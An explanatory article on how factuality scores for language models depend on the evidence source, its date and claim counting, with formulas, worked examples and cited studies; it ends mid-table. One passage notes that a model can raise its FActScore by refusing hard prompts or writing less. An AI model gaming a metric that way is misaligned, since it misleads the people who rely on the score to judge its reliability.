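# How factuality scores for language models depend on the evidence source, its date and the way claims are counted

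## How a factuality score is produced

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text that is sometimes false. A factuality score measures how much of that text agrees with a body of evidence. Researchers use these scores to rank models and to judge whether a new training method has reduced false statements, and companies publish them alongside new models. Because no test can check text against the world directly, every test compares it with a collection of documents or a list of answers that people agreed on beforehand.

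There are two kinds of factuality test. In a short-answer test, the model gets questions that each have one correct answer, and a grader compares its replies with the test's answer key, a fixed list of correct answers. In a long-answer test, the model writes a paragraph or more, and an evaluator breaks the text into short statements and looks for evidence on each. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used both kinds in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, comparing five training methods on tests that included 1,000 short questions from SimpleQA and 495 biography requests from 2023.

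### Short answers and an answer key

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), one human annotator wrote each question and its answer and linked a web page that supported the answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. The annotators had to write questions whose answers would not change over time, though a fixed answer key can still become outdated. Every question also had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that models with training data up to that date could be compared fairly.

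A language model compares each reply with the answer key and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in a 2022 World Cup match, and the answer key gives Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as "incorrect" because part of it contradicts the key, even though that part is hedged. A reply of "I don't know" is an abstention and counts as "not attempted".

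Even here, the ranking depends on how the score treats correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and almost never abstained, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and abstained on 35%. Claude ranks higher when only attempted questions count, with 44.5% correct against 38.0% for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues combined the two percentages into one figure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a later short-answer test, instead subtracts wrong answers from right ones and scores abstentions as zero.

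The answer key also contains errors. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the items were faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, and on others reputable sources conflicted. For example, history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned the set down to 1,000 questions. At one stage they replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

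### Long answers, split into claims

A paragraph is rarely all right or all wrong, so a single verdict on the whole text, or even on one sentence, can hide a mix of confirmed and unconfirmed information. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. In 40% of the sentences, the evidence confirmed some pieces but not others.

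Most evaluators extract claims from an answer, retrieve evidence, verify the claims and then calculate a score, a procedure laid out in *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). A claim is one short statement taken from the answer and checked on its own; Min and colleagues call it an "atomic fact". The evidence comes from a knowledge source, such as a copy of Wikipedia or web search results. A verifier, either a person or another language model, reads the evidence and labels the claim.

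Suppose a model has to write a biography of an invented botanist and produces three sentences:

> Isla Pennock was a Scottish botanist, born in 1871. She taught at the University of Glasgow and wrote a field guide to mosses. She won the Kinnear Medal in 1912 and died in Perth.

An extractor might turn this into eight claims. The knowledge source is one equally invented encyclopedia article about Pennock.

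| Claim | Relevant content of the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pennock was Scottish. | Nationality: Scottish | Supported |
| Pennock was a botanist. | Occupation: botanist | Supported |
| Pennock was born in 1871. | Year of birth: 1871 | Supported |
| Pennock taught at the University of Glasgow. | A lectureship at Glasgow | Supported |
| Pennock wrote a field guide to mosses. | Nothing about any book | Unsupported |
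| Pennock won the Kinnear Medal. | The award of the medal | Supported |
| Pennock won the medal in 1912. | The award, dated 1921 | Unsupported |
| Pennock died in Perth. | Place of death: Perth | Supported |

The article confirms six of the answer's eight claims, so the answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is 75%. The calculation treats the other two claims alike, although the article contradicts the date of the medal and just doesn't mention the moss guide, which Pennock may well have written.

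### FActScore's definition

FActScore, the metric that Min and colleagues introduced, gives this procedure an exact form. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model, $\mathcal{X}$ a set of prompts and $\mathcal{C}$ the knowledge source. For an answer $y$, let $n(y)$ be the number of claims in it and $s(y, \mathcal{C})$ the number of those claims that the source supports. The precision is

$$f(y) = \frac{s(y, \mathcal{C})}{n(y)}.$$

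The model's score is the mean of these shares over the prompts that it answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\,[\,f(\mathcal{M}_x) \mid \mathcal{M}_x \text{ responds}\,].$$

Each answer counts equally toward the score, however long it is. If a model writes one biography with eight claims, of which the source supports six, and another with 20 claims, of which it supports nine, the score is the mean of 75% and 45%, which is 60%. Pooling all 28 claims would give 54%. The score also excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can therefore raise its score by refusing the hard cases or by writing less, and they recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims next to the score.

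The definition rests on three assumptions, and the study's own data show how far each one holds for biographies.

1. *Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.* Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data independently and agreed on about nine claims in ten. Of the disagreements, Min and colleagues put 70% down to claims that really were debatable. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has the word "inventor" in its title, for instance, but the metal detector associated with him had an earlier inventor, so one can argue either way about "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor".
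2. *Every claim weighs the same.* In a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia, "ASAP is a TV show" earned as much credit as a statement about her career would.
3. *The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.* Wikipedia mostly meets this condition for people, with exceptions. Its pages disagreed on whether Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009.

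The symbol $\mathcal{C}$ in the formula stands for the source used to check the text. Earlier work often treated factual precision as agreement with a single global truth. Min and colleagues hold that it should depend on a particular source that the users of the text consider trustworthy, an approach they took from fact-checking research, where sources often conflict. This makes the task manageable, because an annotator can decide whether English Wikipedia supports a statement far more easily than whether the statement is true. A FActScore therefore has no meaning without a named source. The same metric would work with a collection of news articles or scientific papers, but it would give a different score.

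### The human scores of 2023

For the original study, Min and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database, to choose 183 people who had Wikipedia pages and were spread evenly across nationalities and levels of fame. They gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name. The systems were InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two OpenAI models without search, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT split each biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the results. Other annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. The annotation cost about $4 per biography.

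| System | FActScore | Claims per answer | Supported (%) | Not supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 26.3 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 40.8 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 |

PerplexityAI's result surprised the researchers because a system with search could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

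The label shares also show that the published scores count irrelevant claims in the denominator, although the annotators' instructions describe them as claims to remove. For ChatGPT, dividing the 50.0% supported share by the 85.8% of prompts it answered gives the published score of 58.3. Counting only supported and unsupported claims would give roughly 49 for InstructGPT, 65 for ChatGPT and 85 for PerplexityAI. The ranking would not change, but PerplexityAI would gain about 14 points and InstructGPT only seven, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

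The three systems are long out of date, but OpenAI later used the study's FActScore prompts to test the GPT-5 generation. Five models that could browse the web had hallucination rates between 1.0% and 5.7%. In a companion chart, seven models with browsing off had rates between 3.7% and 37.7%. Subtracting these rates from 100 does not make them comparable with the 2023 scores, because using the same prompts does not put two tests on the same scale.

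### Supported is not the same as true

A claim can be true even if the chosen evidence source doesn't support it. Min and colleagues took 30 claims by ChatGPT about little-known people, all judged unsupported by Wikipedia, and searched the rest of the web. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention. Three out of 30 is a small correction from a small sample, and the sample covers only people who have a Wikipedia page. The correction is a minimum rather than an estimate, because failing to find a page that confirms the other 27 claims does not make them false.

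The opposite error, a false claim that the source supports, occurs when the source is wrong. One sentence in Wikipedia's article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala credited him with several debut-director awards for *Kick*, while a table in the same article correctly listed only one. A verifier who found only the sentence would have marked the false claim as supported.

In evaluations that separate contradicted claims from those the evidence doesn't settle, only a small minority of unsupported claims are contradicted. For *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people judge 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Song and colleagues then examined 15 of the inconclusive claims more closely. Two were too vague to check, and reading the full web page confirmed one. Further searching on the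 other 12 found a weak contradiction of one claim and nothing decisive on the rest.

*LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which a language model writes an entire encyclopedia, uses three labels for this reason: supported, refuted and unverifiable. Its *Factuality Evaluation* page reports an audit of 20,092 claims that produced 254 refuted verdicts and 15,390 unverifiable ones, combining checks against Wikipedia and selected websites. Refutations were thus under 2% of the verdicts other than "supported". A factual precision of 60% therefore means that 40% of the claims were not confirmed, and the false share of that 40% could be large or small.

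### From a Wikipedia copy to Google results

FActScore began with human annotators, but Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. For each claim, it retrieves five passages from the person's page in a snapshot of English Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023 and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. With the best configuration for each system, the automatic scores came within two points of the human ones. Because the snapshot is fixed, anyone can rerun the test on the same evidence. But the method works only for subjects with a page, and it assumes that this one page contains the information needed to check the claims.

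SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which appeared in 2024, replaced the snapshot with live search, meaning evidence fetched from a search engine at the moment of scoring. FActScore's extractor leaves pronouns alone and can return "His notable film credits include The Game". This works when the verifier already has the right person's article, but not as a Google query. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE extracts claims with nearly the same prompt as FActScore, then has a language model replace vague references in each claim with names. The model then decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that each remaining claim goes through up to five rounds of Google searches before the model reaches a verdict. *DeepFact* (2026) lists the possible labels as supported, not supported and irrelevant.

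VeriScore, the metric of Song and colleagues, also relies on Google but extracts claims differently. Its extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so the claims already include the necessary names and don't need rewriting. It skips content that can't be checked, such as opinions, advice and fiction, and keeps statements about a single event or state, along with the times and places needed to identify it. VeriScore then uses each claim, word for word, as a search query. The verifier receives up to ten results, but only the title, link and short extract that Google displays for each. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" label. The final score, F1@K, combines precision with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains.

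Rajendhran and colleagues calculated that scoring an average answer of 14 sentences, which yields 23 claims, takes 23 searches, about 60 calls to models or search services, and about 100 seconds. Their VeriFastScore uses each sentence of the answer as a search query and has one trained model extract and label all the claims together. *ElementCheck* (2026) also describes FaStFact, which skips the search for claims that a model can label with high confidence and checks the others against longer documents.

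### One text, several scores

These evaluators share a basic design but can give very different scores. *FaStfact* (2025) ran five of them on one benchmark, where the reference score was 0.792. Their scores ranged from 0.780 to 0.987, with SAFE at 0.960 and VeriScore at 0.899. FaStFact came closest to the reference score, but its developers also built the benchmark, so the ranking of the tools should be treated with some caution, though the spread in scores is harder to dismiss.

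A score published without its conditions is therefore very hard to interpret, but such scores are still published. In September 2026, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised the technical document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this point. They told Fortune that it gave "barely any details" of the company's internal hallucination test and did not even state the number of test items (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026).

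The evidence source, its date and the rules for counting claims can each change a factuality score without any change to the model or its text, as the Pennock biography shows. Adding a library catalogue that lists the moss guide raises the biography's score from 75% to 87.5%. On real biographies, Amatya and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between scores based on Wikipedia and scores based on the web. If an editor later changes Pennock's place of death to Dundee in the original article, checking against the newer version alone gives 62.5%. An extractor that treats "won the Kinnear Medal in 1912" as one claim finds seven claims instead of eight. The original article supports five of them, so the score is 71%.

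## Wikipedia or the open web as the source of evidence

A true claim that the source doesn't mention lowers a factuality score as much as a false one. Sources differ in how many true claims they leave out, so checking the same text against the web instead of Wikipedia changes its score, and the size of the change may differ between models.

### False claims and unmentioned ones

People judged 320 claims for VeriScore and found that 144 lacked support. The evidence contradicted only nine of these. For another 128, the search results didn't settle some part of the claim, and for the remaining seven, the results conflicted.

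For some claims, few web pages would settle the question either way. For example, GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues found no search result that mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so they counted the claim as unsupported, but this is very little evidence that it is false.

The rate of one in 16 does not apply generally, though. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. For example, PerplexityAI called the baseball player Eric Hacker "Pitcher of the Year", but Wikipedia had "Pitcher of the Week". Biographies contain many dates, titles and awards, and an encyclopedia article often gives the correct ones.

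For another seven of the 30, the researchers read whole pages and treated the lack of a mention as evidence against the claim. PerplexityAI had listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films, but Faye's page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. This is decent evidence, because a notable role should appear on at least one of the two pages. They applied the same reasoning to a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, but the evidence there is much weaker, because an article can easily leave out an actor's donations.

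Some newer evaluators distinguish these cases. In *OpenFC* (2026), a checker that searches the open web chooses among "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence". Most published scores still use two labels.

### From the true share to the score

A short equation shows what a two-label score measures. Let $p$ be the share of a model's claims that are true. Let $s$ be the chance that the evaluator confirms a true claim, and $f$ the chance that it confirms a false one. The evaluator then confirms a fraction $s$ of the true claims, which contributes $ps$ to the score, and a fraction $f$ of the false claims, which contributes $(1-p)f$. The observed score $q$ is the sum:

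$$q = ps + (1-p)f.$$

The value of $s$ depends first on coverage, the share of true claims that text in the source can confirm. It also depends on whether the search finds that text and the verifier reads it correctly. The value of $f$ is above zero because sources contain errors and verifiers make mistakes.

Anyone who knows $s$ and $f$ can work backwards to the true share. Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $q - f = p(s - f)$, and therefore

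$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

The correction works as long as $s$ is larger than $f$, meaning the evaluator confirms true claims more often than false ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. They credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

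Lee and colleagues also work out the direction of the error. The raw score equals the true share only at the point where

$$p = \frac{f}{f + (1-s)}.$$

If an evaluator confirms 70% of true claims and 5% of false ones, its errors cancel when one claim in seven is true, because it then misses as many true claims as it wrongly confirms false ones. The score is too high if a smaller share of claims is true and too low if a larger share is. Any model worth using gets far more than one claim in seven right, so a source with large gaps will understate its factuality.

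### How the more accurate model can score lower

Scores that are too low in the same way for every model would still be useful for ranking them, but the ranking can be wrong when $s$ differs between models.

In a hypothetical example, two models write biographies. Model A keeps to the main facts of a career, and 80% of its claims are true. Model B also covers relatives, minor roles and early jobs, which encyclopedia articles often leave out, and 85% of its claims are true. An evaluator using Wikipedia confirms 90% of A's true claims and 70% of B's. Using the open web, which covers more, it confirms 95% of each model's true claims. With either source, it also wrongly confirms 5% of each model's false claims.

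| Model and source | True claims per 100 | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Wikipedia | 80 | 72.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| B, Wikipedia | 85 | 59.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A, web | 80 | 76.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| B, web | 85 | 80.75 | 0.75 | 0.815 |

Model A leads by 13 points when responses are checked against Wikipedia, but model B leads by 4.5 points when the same responses are checked against the web, which is close to the true difference of five.

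A gap smaller than the one between 90% and 70% can also reverse the models' order. The equation can be written as $q = f + p(s-f)$, so when $f$ is the same for both models, their order depends on the product $p(s-f)$. With A's values fixed, B scores lower than A if its $s$ drops below 0.85. Here, a five-point difference in how well the source covers the two models' true claims cancels a five-point difference in the share of their claims that are true.

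Errors in the source also affect scores, because they can lead it to confirm false claims. If the source confirms a share $s$ of true claims and a share $f$ of false ones, and both shares are the same for two models, the difference between the models' scores is $(s-f)$ times the true difference. A source that confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones preserves 90% of the difference. If it confirms 25% of false claims instead, only 70% remains. The models stay in the same order but become harder to tell apart.

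### Why a correction rarely rescues the comparison

In the example, the inverted equation recovers the correct values. A's Wikipedia score gives $(0.73-0.05)/(0.90-0.05) = 0.80$, and B's gives $(0.6025-0.05)/(0.70-0.05) = 0.85$. But each model needs its own value of $s$, and measuring it means paying people to label that model's claims.

Measuring $s$ and $f$ once and using them for every model can't correct a wrong ranking, because this subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number. With a shared $s$ of 0.80, A's corrected score is 0.91 and B's is 0.74, so A's false lead grows from 13 points to 17.

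Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data, though the language models there were grading answers to test questions rather than checking claims against a source. Two judges graded biology answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference $s-f$ was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other for Gemma, but 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. For biology, a shared correction produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends measuring $s-f$ separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison, which removes much of the shortcut's saving.

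Separate corrections have a cost of their own, because small labelled samples leave $s$ and $f$ uncertain. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, with $n$ claims in the test and a labelled sample of $m_1$ true and $m_0$ false claims, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

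Suppose that people label 100 true and 100 false claims for each of the invented models, and that the test is so large that the first term is negligible. On Wikipedia, the 95% margin is about six points either way for A and 12 for B, and on the web it is about four points for each. For either source, the margins are too wide to establish a true difference of five points between the models, even with 400 labelled claims.

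Measuring $s$ also introduces a bias that more labels won't remove. It requires claims known to be true, and people mostly know a claim is true because they found it in some source. True claims that nobody has documented never enter the sample, so the measured $s$ will tend to be too high and the corrected score too low. For these reasons, the equation is more useful for judging whether a comparison is at risk than for repairing it.

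### The same biographies against two sources

Amatya and colleagues kept the biographies fixed and changed the evidence. The biographies came from six versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One was the model as released. The other five had extra training meant to make them more factual, using FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH.

In the first round, VeriScore extracted the claims and checked each against ten web search results. In the second, the same verifier checked the claims against the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, using a keyword search (BM25) to select 25-word passages from the article. The comparison covered the 489 people who had an article and for whom every version produced an answer.

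Precision fell by about twenty points for the versions that write normal-length answers. Wikipedia confirmed only two fifths of the claims that the web had confirmed, while the web confirmed nearly all of those that Wikipedia had. Web search results often include Wikipedia pages, which helps explain the second result.

The two headline figures are consistent, since two fifths of the base model's 35.1% web precision is 14%, a drop of 21 points. But subtracting twenty points from any web score isn't a reliable way to predict a Wikipedia score. A model that starts at 90% would drop 54 points if it kept two fifths. A stronger model might well keep a larger fraction, for example if it wrote more often about facts that encyclopedias record.

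Part of the loss may come from the search rather than the article. Windows of 25 words can separate a statement from the sentence that explains it, and the verifier sometimes misjudged the passages it received. The two-fifths figure therefore applies to this particular way of using Wikipedia, and a patient reader might confirm more of the claims from the same article.

The ranking changed as well. These were the scores on the web:

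| Version | Web precision (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FAITH | 37.4 | 0.6 |
| Base model | 35.1 | 27.6 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 27.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 25.4 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 23.5 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 29.8 |

With Wikipedia as the source, FLAME and FactGRPO went from scoring below the base model to scoring above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. KnowRL still scored significantly below the base model. FAITH still had the highest precision, but its score means little here because its answers are a few words long and contain less than one claim on average.

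This result is milder than the reversal between the invented models, because no version went from clearly better to clearly worse. On the web, FactGRPO scored less than a point below the base model, and the difference was not statistically significant. With Wikipedia as the source, it scored significantly higher than the base model. The choice of source therefore matters to someone deciding whether a training method works. A researcher with only the Wikipedia scores would report that FactGRPO improves precision on biographies, while one with only the web scores would report no improvement.

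Off-topic claims probably explain much of the new ranking. When these models lack information about a person, they often write about a related topic. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the FactGRPO version explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. Such statements are easy to confirm on the web, but Suarez's Wikipedia article is unlikely to include them. When Amatya and colleagues kept the web evidence but discounted off-topic claims, FLAME and FactGRPO rose above the base model there too, with 29.4% and 30.1% against 28.3%.

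Off-topic claims, however, explain at most a fifth of the drop. The base model's answers contained 12.0 web-supported claims on average, of which 1.4 were off-topic. Using the article, the evaluator could confirm only two fifths of the 12, so about seven lost support. The rest of the lost claims were statements about the person that the evaluator could confirm on the web but not in the article.

### Three claims out of thirty

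In 2023, Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence on 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people and confirmed only three, or a tenth. They concluded that Wikipedia contains most of the important information about people that they could find anywhere. That share seems hard to reconcile with the finding that Wikipedia misses three fifths.

The two figures conflict much less when they have the same denominator. The three out of 30 is a share of the claims that Wikipedia did not support, while the three fifths is a share of the claims that the web supported. For the base model in the later study, about 35 claims in 100 had web support and about 14 had Wikipedia support. Of the 86 without Wikipedia support, about 21, or 24%, had web support, compared with 10% of the 30 claims in 2023. If the true rate in 2023 had also been 24%, a sample of 30 would have produced three or fewer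 confirmed claims about one time in 20. The difference is probably real, but 30 claims are too few to be sure.

The spot check is less reassuring when converted into the share of supported claims that Wikipedia confirms. Of every 100 claims ChatGPT made about the most obscure people, Wikipedia supported 16. If a tenth of the other 84 had support elsewhere on the web, that would add about eight claims, and Wikipedia would have confirmed 16 out of 24, or two thirds. This figure is rough because the 30 claims in the spot check came from a slightly wider group of people than the 16% did. When a model invents most of what it writes about a person, a low rate of rescued claims can hide a large gap in Wikipedia's coverage, because the false claims far outnumber the true ones that Wikipedia left out.

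Several differences between the studies could account for the remaining distance between two thirds and two fifths.

- *How much of Wikipedia counted.* The annotators of 2023 could use all of English Wikipedia, while the later test used only the subject's article. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore as a member of its staff, for example, but Arbore's own page doesn't mention the paper. Even the annotators missed this one, so the freedom to look elsewhere helped only when they used it.
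- *Off-topic claims.* In 2023, annotators gave irrelevant claims a label of their own before checking the rest, so the 30 claims were all about the person in question. The later comparison included claims about soil types.
- *The model.* ChatGPT declined about one biography request in seven. The versions of Llama often kept writing, and general statements fill an answer with material that the web can confirm and a biography can't.
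- *The checker.* A person who searches by hand can follow up a lead, as with the memoir by Hibo Wardere that turned up in Google Books. An automatic verifier with ten search results has less to go on, but it may also accept a loose match that a careful person would reject.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. The first seems likely to matter most, since its restriction applies to every claim. It is also the easiest to test, because that would only require checking the later study's claims against the whole of Wikipedia.

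### One article, search results, or both

A third study, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used people with full access to the internet as its standard. Three annotators independently judged each of the 786 claims in a sample of 18 biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, and the majority verdict became the reference. The researchers then measured how often three automatic evaluators agreed with it. One was their own, BAFE, which checks every claim against a Wikipedia page and then checks only the unsupported ones with a single Google search.

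| Evaluator | Evidence | Agreement (%) | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97 | $0.021 | 0.67 |
| SAFE | Google results | 84.48 | $0.493 | 28.70 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then Google | 89.31 | $0.067 | 7.17 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low agreement mainly to its reliance on a single page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty contained the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't name the director, so FActScore rejected the claim, although the film's page confirms it. The gap is in Flaherty's page and not in Wikipedia, as with *Românul*.

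The table probably makes the web look somewhat better than it is as a source of evidence. The annotators were instructed to compare each claim with sources such as Wikipedia and Google results, and to mark it unsupported if they couldn't infer it from reliable sources. Their verdicts therefore measure support in a very wide range of sources, and an evaluator that searches the same range will tend to agree with them. A true claim that nobody had put online would count as unsupported for both the annotators and SAFE. The 14.5-point gap between FActScore and SAFE also isn't purely an effect of the source, because the three evaluators differ in other ways. FActScore, for instance, may have to judge a claim about "the film" without knowing which film.

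The gap between SAFE and BAFE is more interesting, because both use Google and BAFE runs fewer searches. Two of Zhao and colleagues' cases show how a full Wikipedia article can supply context that short search extracts lack. One claim was that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article support this, but no single extract in Google's results stated it, and SAFE rejected the claim. The other claim correctly gave the film *City of God* four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning a line with the film's "75 wins & 50 nominations" across all awards, next to a mention of the Academy Awards, and the evaluator mistook the 50 for Oscar nominations.

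Checking two sources in turn can let through more false claims, an effect that the agreement figures don't show separately. A claim passes if either source appears to confirm it, so adding a second source can raise both $s$ and $f$ but can't lower either. If each check independently lets through 5% of false claims, the two together let through almost 10%. BAFE evidently gained more from the extra coverage than it lost by passing more false claims, at least on biographies. The balance could be different on topics where the web repeats popular errors.

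The case for Wikipedia is that volunteers correct it, its articles put related facts in one place, and a dated copy lets another laboratory repeat a test on the same text. However, its reliability is harder to verify than its reputation suggests. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) traced claims from 1,485 articles about people, including all those in the FActScore study, back to their evidence. They used a language model as the annotator after finding that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the part of the data they analysed, the cited sources that anyone can open online did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body of the articles. The body did not support 19.3% of the claims in the introductions, which are supposed to summarise it. The unsupported claims in the introductions were often dates and places of birth or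 death that appeared nowhere else on the page.

Those percentages are not error rates, because many articles cite books and paywalled newspapers, which Walden and colleagues call clearly legitimate but could not check at scale. A date of birth that appears only in the introduction is also usually correct. The study does show that an evaluator who relies on Wikipedia is often trusting an editor's reading of a book the evaluator has never seen. Nobody has measured how many of the untraceable claims are wrong, so $f$, the chance of confirming a false claim, remains quite uncertain.

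The web covers far more people and far more about each of them. It includes people without an English Wikipedia article, who would otherwise drop out of the test or appear only in another language edition. But web pages vary widely in quality, no editor has reconciled them with each other, and the evaluator reads only the ones the search engine returns. A widely copied mistake is a particular danger, because a model that learned it from the web will repeat it and the search will find pages that confirm it.

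When comparing models, it matters more that the source covers their claims equally well than that it is free of errors. In the example with invented models, a few points of difference in $s$ can reverse a ranking, while a moderate and equal $f$ only narrows the gaps. The web, or Wikipedia followed by the web, is therefore a better choice for comparisons than the subject's article alone. The single article is still reasonable for a narrower question, such as whether a model reproduces what an encyclopedia contains, or when exact repeatability matters more than the level of the score.

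If the budget allows, scoring models against both sources is better than choosing one. A lead that appears with only one source, like FactGRPO's, may come from the kind of claims the model writes, so a lead that appears with both is more convincing. Amatya and colleagues found a lead with both sources when they tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the developers of FactAlign. On 190 prompts, it beat the original model on F1@100, a version of F1@K, by 2.68 points with evidence from web search and by 3.13 points with 33 million passages from a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The passages came from the whole encyclopedia, so a claim about a film could be checked against the film's own page.

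## Languages, subjects and sources that disagree

A source may confirm most true claims about an American senator but few about a Bengali novelist or the right dose of a drug. A text's factuality score therefore also depends on its language and subject.

### Other editions of Wikipedia

Volunteers write each language edition of Wikipedia separately, and the editions differ greatly in size. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether eight other editions could replace the English one as evidence. For 157 people from the FActScore study, which already had human labels, they swapped the English articles for machine translations of the German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean and Bengali articles. They then compared the automatic scores with the human scores.

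The error was close to zero with English Wikipedia, larger with the French, Spanish and German editions, and larger still with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. Many people lack an article in the smaller editions, so each edition's result covers a different group of people.

Translation doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers translated human-labelled biographies into each language and back, then scored them against English Wikipedia, the mean error never exceeded about four points. Article length matters more, and the error fell roughly linearly as the word count rose. Even for people chosen because their Korean articles were unusually long, the translated articles averaged 1,521 words, against 5,144 for the English ones. A short article lowers $s$, the evaluator's chance of confirming a true claim.

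Merging editions recovered much of the loss. The Asian-language editions together had an error of about 0.2, close to that of a single European edition. The error was close to zero when all the European editions, or all the non-English ones, were merged. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored contradictions between the merged articles.

### Evidence in the language of the answer

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, asked six open models for biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. They checked each answer against the article in the same language, and also checked an English translation of the answer against the English article. They grouped the languages by their share of the text in a large web crawl.

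| Language of the answer | Score on English Wikipedia (%) | Score on same-language Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium-resource, such as Korean and Hindi | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Low-resource, such as Bengali and Swahili | 47.6 | 44.4 |

Both tests check English answers against the same articles, so the 1.5-point difference between the columns for English is a rough guide to the noise. The drops of 11 and 13.5 points are far larger, but the source may not explain all of them, because the same-language test also relied on a small verifier in languages it handles less well. The small drop for low-resource languages is hard to interpret because the two scores count different claims. The extractor found 53 claims per answer in the same-language test and only 34 in the English one.

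*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) compares evidence sources using human checkers, so an automatic verifier does not affect the comparison. Native speakers labelled claims in biographies that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro wrote of 32 people per language. They judged the claims once with a Wikipedia page in their language and once with the whole internet.

| Language | Model | One Wikipedia page (%) | Internet (%) |
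|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Gemini Pro | 75.3 | 82.9 |
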